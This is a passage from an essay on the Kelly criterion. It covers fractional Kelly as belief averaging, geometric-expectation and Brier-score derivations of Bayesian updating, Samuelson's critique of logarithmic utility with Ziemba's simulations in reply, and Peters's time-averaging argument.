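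The same equivalence holds for any fraction. A bettor who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount is fully Kelly betting on a probability that is one quarter their own and three quarters the market's. *Never go full Kelly*, a post on LessWrong, describes a case in which this kind of average is the correct Bayesian estimate. If the bettor and the market have each measured the same underlying frequency with normally distributed errors, the bettor's own estimate should get the weight

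σ²(market) / (σ²(bettor) + σ²(market))

where σ² is the variance of each error. An equal split is right when the two are equally accurate.

But a bettor who keeps staking half the Kelly amount is not updating that split by Bayes' rule. If the coin lands heads, the half that follows the narrator's view has $60 and the market half has $50. Bayes' rule requires this ratio of 6 to 5, because the probability of heads was 60 percent in the narrator's view and 50 percent in the market's. If the money stayed where it is, the bettor would stake $12 on the next toss. A half-Kelly bettor stakes $11, as if the narrator had reset both halves to $55 by moving $5 to the market. Garrabrant describes this as subsidizing his deference to the market, which he finds reasonable because he doesn't fully trust his own reasoning.

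He considers only a win. After a loss, the narrator's half has $40 and the market's half still has $50. Resetting them to $45 each moves $5 from the market's half to the narrator's, even though the narrator's view has just done worse, and makes the next stake $9 instead of $8. Half Kelly keeps the two views at equal weight whatever happens, so after a loss it defers to the market less than Bayes' rule would. This is a different policy from giving the market extra credit, though someone who distrusts their own ability to learn from results might still want it.

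*Kelly bet or update*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that someone who always stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount is acting as if they had only 25 percent confidence in their own view, and should ask whether they do or whether they just dislike losing. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose raising the fraction when the bettor does better than the market and lowering it when the bettor does worse, which amounts to leaving the $60 and $50 where they are. They think it is often prudent to give the market a large weight. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

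They also simulated a market in which all 100 bettors staked one fifth of the Kelly amount. The price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. It closely followed a weighted frequency in which each result counts 4 percent less with every round, so a result from 17 rounds ago has half the weight of the latest one. The price in a market of fractional Kelly bettors therefore gives less weight to older evidence, whereas a Bayesian who thought the coin's bias was fixed would weight all results equally.

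### Choosing beliefs by geometric expectation

Bayes' rule also follows from a calculation that involves no money. Garrabrant gives it in *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality*, another post of the sequence. Let P₀ be a person's old probabilities over possible worlds and P₁ the new ones. He proposes choosing the P₁ that maximizes

G over w drawn from P₀ of P₁(w)

which is the geometric expectation of the probability that the new beliefs give to the true world, according to the old beliefs. Without new evidence, the best choice is to keep P₁ = P₀. Maximizing the arithmetic expectation instead would put all the probability on whichever world was likeliest to begin with.

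Marge's first toss shows how an observation enters. She has four possible worlds, and her old probabilities are:

- the narrator is right and the coin lands heads: 0.30
- the narrator is right and the coin lands tails: 0.20
- Kelly is right and the coin lands heads: 0.05
- Kelly is right and the coin lands tails: 0.45

When she sees heads, she must give the two tails worlds a probability of zero. But the geometric expectation still includes these worlds, with exponents of 0.20 and 0.45, so the product is zero whatever probabilities she gives the other two. Garrabrant solves this by requiring only that heads get a probability of at least b, finding the beliefs that maximize the product, and letting b approach 1.

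With b = 0.99, Marge has 0.99 to divide between the heads worlds. The relevant part of the product is P₁(narrator, heads)^0.30 × P₁(Kelly, heads)^0.05. This is largest when the shares are proportional to the exponents, as in the 60 to 40 split of the Nash bargain, so the narrator's view gets about 0.849 and Kelly's 0.141. The remaining 0.01 goes to the tails worlds in the ratio 20 to 45. As b approaches 1, the probabilities of the heads worlds approach 6/7 and 1/7, which match both Bayes' rule and the shares of wealth from the bets. If Marge maximized the arithmetic expectation instead, she would become certain that the narrator is right, just as the narrator ends up with all the money when everyone stakes everything.

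Garrabrant admits that this is a more complicated way to reach a familiar rule, and his summary of the sequence lists Bayesian updating as only "(arguably)" a technique of geometric rationality. The benefit is that the method also works with other constraints. For example, a person who learns that two events are independent can look for the highest-scoring beliefs under which those events are independent.

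The result depends on the geometric expectation, which amounts to using a logarithmic score. A different score can lead to different beliefs. Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, examines the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. If Marge minimizes its expected value over all four worlds while requiring heads to have probability 1, she splits the missing 0.65 equally between the two heads worlds instead of multiplying both by the same factor. She ends with 0.625 for the narrator and 0.375 for Kelly.

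Levinstein thinks this way of updating is absurd. In one of his examples, a person is almost sure that a car is blue, considers ghosts very unlikely, and sees no connection between the two. When the person becomes 99 percent sure that the car is red, their probability that ghosts exist jumps from about 0.05 percent to 47 percent. With a logarithmic score, it doesn't change. This is a strong argument for the logarithmic score over the Brier score in this kind of calculation, but it relies on already having judged which ways of updating are sensible, so anyone persuaded by it can't then cite the logarithmic score as independent proof that Bayes' rule is correct.

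Levinstein points out that almost any reasonable inaccuracy score leads to Bayes' rule if the expectation covers only the worlds that remain possible. Marge would ignore the tails worlds and weight the heads worlds at 0.30 and 0.05, without needing a limit. But keeping those relative weights after discarding the other worlds is already most of what Bayes' rule requires.

The betting derivation has a similar gap. Wealth follows Bayes' rule because each bettor divides their money in proportion to their probabilities, and someone who doubts that wealth or confidence should change this way has no reason to accept that division. The two derivations also give each other little support, because the Kelly bettor and the forecaster with a logarithmic score are solving the same problem under the same assumption.

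## Samuelson's critique and the dispute over logarithmic utility

The fairness argument and the logarithmic score each depend on an assumption that a bettor can reject. The long-run argument starts from the desire to end up with more money, which almost everyone has.

### What the long-run theorems prove

Kelly compared two gamblers who face the same bets in a game that never ends, each staking a fixed fraction of their capital. With probability one, the gambler who uses the Kelly fraction eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. After N rounds, the difference between the logarithms of their wealth is roughly N times the difference between their growth rates. The effect of luck grows only with the square root of N, so the difference in growth rates eventually outweighs it. Kelly noted that his proof didn't cover rivals who vary their fraction from round to round.

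In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Leo Breiman compared a Kelly bettor with a rival who starts with the same sum and may use any strategy. After any number of rounds, the ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1, so the rival has at most a 10 percent chance of holding at least ten times as much as the Kelly bettor. If the rival's strategy is essentially different, the ratio goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

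A rival's strategy is "essentially different" if its shortfalls in expected logarithm of growth, measured against the Kelly bettor's in each round, add up to infinity. Someone who makes one oversized bet at the start and then follows Kelly forever doesn't meet this condition, and with luck may stay ahead for good. Breiman also proved that in most games, once the target fortune is large enough, the Kelly bettor reaches it in fewer rounds on average than a rival with a different strategy.

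### Samuelson's gamble

Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, accepted such theorems but denied that they determine what an investor should do. Samuelson (1979), in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, concedes in words of one syllable that the Kelly bettor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where "me" is someone who bets to suit their own taste for risk. He argues that the probability of being ahead does not measure how far ahead or behind an investor is, and that an investor must weigh both to maximize expected utility.

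Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) illustrates this with the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every tails. At any fixed price per game, the probability that a player comes out ahead by any given amount approaches 1 as they keep playing. If only that probability mattered, a million dollars a game would be a good price for a long enough series.

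Fight Finance, a teaching website, describes another gamble, which Samuelson used in 1971. It returns $2.70 or $0.30 per dollar with equal chance. The arithmetic expectation is $1.50 per dollar and the geometric expectation is $0.90, so a Kelly bettor who must stake everything or nothing would stay out. If the investor can instead stake a share f of their wealth in each round and keep the rest in cash, each round multiplies their wealth by 1 + 1.7f or 1 − 0.7f.

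The best share depends on the investor's utility function. Samuelson described three investors in letters to William Ziemba, a finance scholar who defends Kelly betting. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls them Tom, Dick and Harriet. In this gamble they would bet as follows.

| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Share staked | Median wealth, per round | Expected wealth, per round |
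|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | √w | 84% | no growth | +42% |
| Dick (Kelly) | ln w | 42% | +10% | +21% |
| Harriet | −1/w | 20% | +7% | +10% |

Tom's expected utility grows by a factor of about 1.100 per round at his own stake and 1.075 at Dick's. Because the rounds are independent, the expected square root of final wealth is the product of the expected square roots of each round's growth factor, so the best stake for one round is the best for any number. After 100 rounds, Tom's expected utility is about ten times as high at his own stake as at Dick's, so copying Dick is as bad for him as losing 99 percent of his money at the start and then betting his own way.

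Dick will still probably end up richer than Tom. He finishes behind only if at least 61 of the 100 rounds are wins, which has a probability of 1.8 percent. With 50 wins, Dick turns each starting dollar into about $13,800, while Tom ends with what he started with. With 71 wins, however, Tom has about 9,000 times as much as Dick.

Tom knows all these figures and prefers his plan, so a theorem about who usually finishes ahead can't show that he has made a mistake, even though many people would find him reckless. Kelly conceded this for a game that ends after N bets, writing that whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

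### The runs that decide expected utility

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, work out which runs matter to investors like Tom. (This Samuelson is Larry Samuelson of Yale.) They begin with constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility functions that includes Tom's, Dick's and Harriet's. An investor with this kind of utility function stakes the same share of their wealth on a given gamble, however wealthy they are.

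Suppose the investor wins a share q of the rounds. When the chance of winning each round is one half, the probability of a share close to q shrinks over N rounds roughly like e^(−I(q)N), where

I(q) = q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q))

If wealth grows at the rate r(q) in such a run, Tom's utility grows like e^(r(q)N/2), since he takes the square root. Runs near q therefore contribute about

e^((r(q)/2 − I(q))N)

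to his expected utility. Over a long horizon, almost all of it comes from the q with the largest exponent.

At Tom's stake, a run with 50 percent wins has an exponent of zero, because his wealth doesn't grow. The exponent is largest at q = 17/24, or about 71 percent, where his utility grows at a rate of 0.185 per round and the probability shrinks at 0.090. The exponent there is the difference, 0.095, which is the logarithm of the factor of 1.100 by which his expected utility grows each round. In 100 rounds, the chance of 71 or more wins is about 1 in 60,000. Even so, roughly 99 percent of Tom's expected utility comes from the runs with at least 61 wins, in which he finishes ahead of Dick.

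Eden and colleagues prove that over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion holds the same portfolio as a Kelly bettor with a distorted belief about how often each outcome will occur. Tom bets like a Kelly bettor who expects to win 71 percent of the rounds. Harriet, whose expected utility depends mostly on unusually bad runs, bets like one who expects to win 39 percent. Both are right about the odds. The distortion comes from their utility functions and disappears only when utility is logarithmic.

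Information about the future therefore becomes almost worthless to these investors. Over a long enough horizon, Tom would not give up even a small part of his growth rate in every round to learn in advance how many rounds he will win. The forecast would help him most in ordinary runs, which contribute almost nothing to his expected utility, and he already bets correctly for the runs that do contribute.

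Whether unlikely runs should count for so much is the central question in the disagreement between Kelly and Paul Samuelson, and Eden and colleagues take no position on it. They mention both the view that fear of catastrophes belongs in expected utility theory and the view that people who chase negligible chances of enormous rewards are fanatics. Someone who ignores the very lucky runs has a reason to reject Tom's 84 percent. But if they also ignore the very unlucky runs, they must tell Harriet to double her stake, and her caution looks much more sensible than Tom's boldness. They also have to say how unlikely a run must be before it stops counting.

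### Ziemba's defence

Ziemba grants that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and defends Kelly betting as a useful strategy for investors who want fast growth. His evidence includes a simulation with $1,000 at the start and 700 bets, each with an expected return of $1.14 per dollar. The bets range from a 57 percent chance at even odds, on which the Kelly stake is 14 percent of wealth, to a 19 percent chance at odds of 5 to 1, on which it is 2.8 percent. The results of 1,000 trials were:

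| Result | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Trials ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Trials ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

In the worst trial, the Kelly bettor made 700 favourable bets without borrowing and lost more than 98 percent of the money. Ziemba uses this result to illustrate Samuelson's warning. Half Kelly roughly halves the median but cuts the number of trials that end without a profit from 130 to 46. These figures can help someone choose between the two strategies, but they don't determine which is better. Harriet would favour something close to half Kelly, and Samuelson suggested to Ziemba that a utility function like hers fits the evidence on investors better.

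Ziemba's own trading was cautious too. When he and a colleague first traded a seasonal pattern in stock futures, the full Kelly stake came to nearly 75 percent of their wealth. They bet a quarter of that because of transaction costs, margin requirements and other uncertainties.

Ziemba also quotes a defence by the economist Harry Markowitz, who replaces the utility of final wealth with the utility of the investor's growth rate. If that utility function stays the same as the game gets longer, the Kelly strategy becomes optimal in the limit for many utility functions besides the logarithm. The growth rate settles near its expected value, so anyone who prefers a higher rate will want the strategy with the highest expected rate. But the value of a given sum then depends on the length of the game. Doubling one's money is a growth rate of about 7 percent per round over ten rounds and 0.7 percent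 over 100, so an investor who cares only about the rate will be much less pleased to have doubled their money in the longer game. Tom cares about how much money he ends up with, so Markowitz's defence gives him no reason to change his stake.

### Repeated bets or logarithmic utility?

Some defenders of Kelly betting say, as Kelly did, that the rule depends on bets being repeated and not on how anyone values money. Their opponents reply that every good argument for the rule assumes logarithmic utility at some point.

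Repeating a gamble isn't enough to justify the Kelly stake. As with the 60 percent coin, an investor with linear utility should stake everything in every round of Samuelson's gamble, and will almost certainly end up nearly broke. Most people find this absurd, which is good evidence that their utility isn't linear. But their reaction doesn't show that their utility is logarithmic, since Tom and Harriet also refuse to stake everything.

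Ziemba cites results by Samuelson and Jan Mossin showing that investors whose utilities are powers of wealth, such as Tom and Harriet, keep the same mix from the first round to the last when the rounds are independent. A long series of future bets therefore does not make these investors behave more like Kelly bettors.

A more promising argument is that, over enough rounds, Kelly betting gives a higher median than any other fixed stake. The median alone is a poor guide, because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst 49 percent of outcomes are. But Kelly betting also eventually gives the best result at every other fixed percentile, such as the 10th or 90th. If it were best at every percentile at once, everyone who prefers more money to less would choose it, whatever their utility function.

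After any finite number of rounds, though, a larger stake does better in the luckiest runs. After 100 rounds of Samuelson's gamble, Tom, who stakes more, finishes ahead of Dick in the luckiest 1.8 percent of runs. With more rounds, that share shrinks but Tom's lead within it grows, and it grows fast enough to compensate for someone with Tom's utility function.

Even linear utility can lead to Kelly betting. Suppose 1,000 people play Samuelson's gamble with the Kelly stake and another 1,000 stake everything. If both groups play for long enough, the Kelly group will almost certainly have more money in total, because every all-in player will be nearly broke. But if the number of rounds is fixed and the groups are made large enough, the all-in group will almost certainly have more, because a few of its members will be extremely rich.

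An ordinary expectation corresponds to fixing the number of rounds and letting the groups grow ever larger. To recover the Kelly stake, one has to fix the group size and let the number of rounds grow without limit. This gives a consistent way to compare strategies in an endless game without invoking logarithms. But it also excludes lucky runs from the comparison, so it assumes that they can be ignored, which Samuelson denied.

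### Averaging over time

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) offers a more ambitious way to avoid utility functions. Ole Peters argues that an expectation averages over parallel universes, one for each way chance might turn out, while a gambler lives through a single universe over time. He thinks the expectation matters only if many players share their winnings or it equals what one player gets over time.

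Peters uses a gamble, also presented by Fight Finance, that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average wealth of a very large group of players rises by 5 percent per round, but a single player who keeps everything in the gamble loses about 5 percent per round in the long run. Peters therefore judges gambles by their growth over time. For the St Petersburg game, he gets essentially the same formula as Bernoulli without assuming anything about the value of money. His observation that nobody can move money between parallel universes resembles Garrabrant's reply that a bettor who wins on heads can't compensate the one who loses on tails.

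The difficulty is deciding what to average. Wealth that keeps growing has no stable average over time, so Peters averages its growth rate instead. That rate depends on the ratio of wealth in one round to that in the round before, and working with ratios instead of differences amounts to taking a logarithm. Samuelson had already called maximizing the average compound return arbitrary in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a 1971 paper reprinted in 2011.

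Peters can answer that the choice depends on how the gamble works. The ratios have a stable average if winnings compound, and the differences do if each round adds or subtracts a fixed sum, as for Kelly's gambler with a dollar a week. This is a reasonable way to pick a quantity with a stable average, but it doesn't explain why an investor should maximize that quantity. Tom, for example, still prefers to stake 84 percent even though he knows that his long-run growth rate is zero.

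*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gains and losses were added to or subtracted from it. Peters's theory predicts this change, while a utility function that stays the same in both settings does not. The result supports the theory as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't give Tom a reason to bet less.

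### The long run in Garrabrant's case

Garrabrant's fairness argument doesn't depend on a long run or logarithmic utility. It doesn't even require his premise that the possible selves value money linearly. If each self has Tom's square-root utility and the zero point is having no money, the bargain maximizes the geometric expectation of the square root of wealth. This equals the square root of the geometric expectation of wealth, so the selves still agree to stake 42 percent.

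Samuelson's critique therefore shows that fairness can lower expected utility, but it doesn't refute the fairness argument. If Tom bargains this way in every round, his expected utility grows by a factor of 1.075 instead of 1.100. He has to think that fairness to his possible selves is worth that loss.

The critique does count against the long-run argument, which Garrabrant calls very good. He also uses the argument to suggest that natural selection may have favoured people who average geometrically. The argument has some force there, because Breiman's theorems describe who will probably end up with most of the money, whatever anyone prefers. As advice to an individual, it is much weaker than Garrabrant's praise implies. It can persuade someone who cares about probably finishing ahead, but it gives Tom no reason to stop caring about how much he might win.
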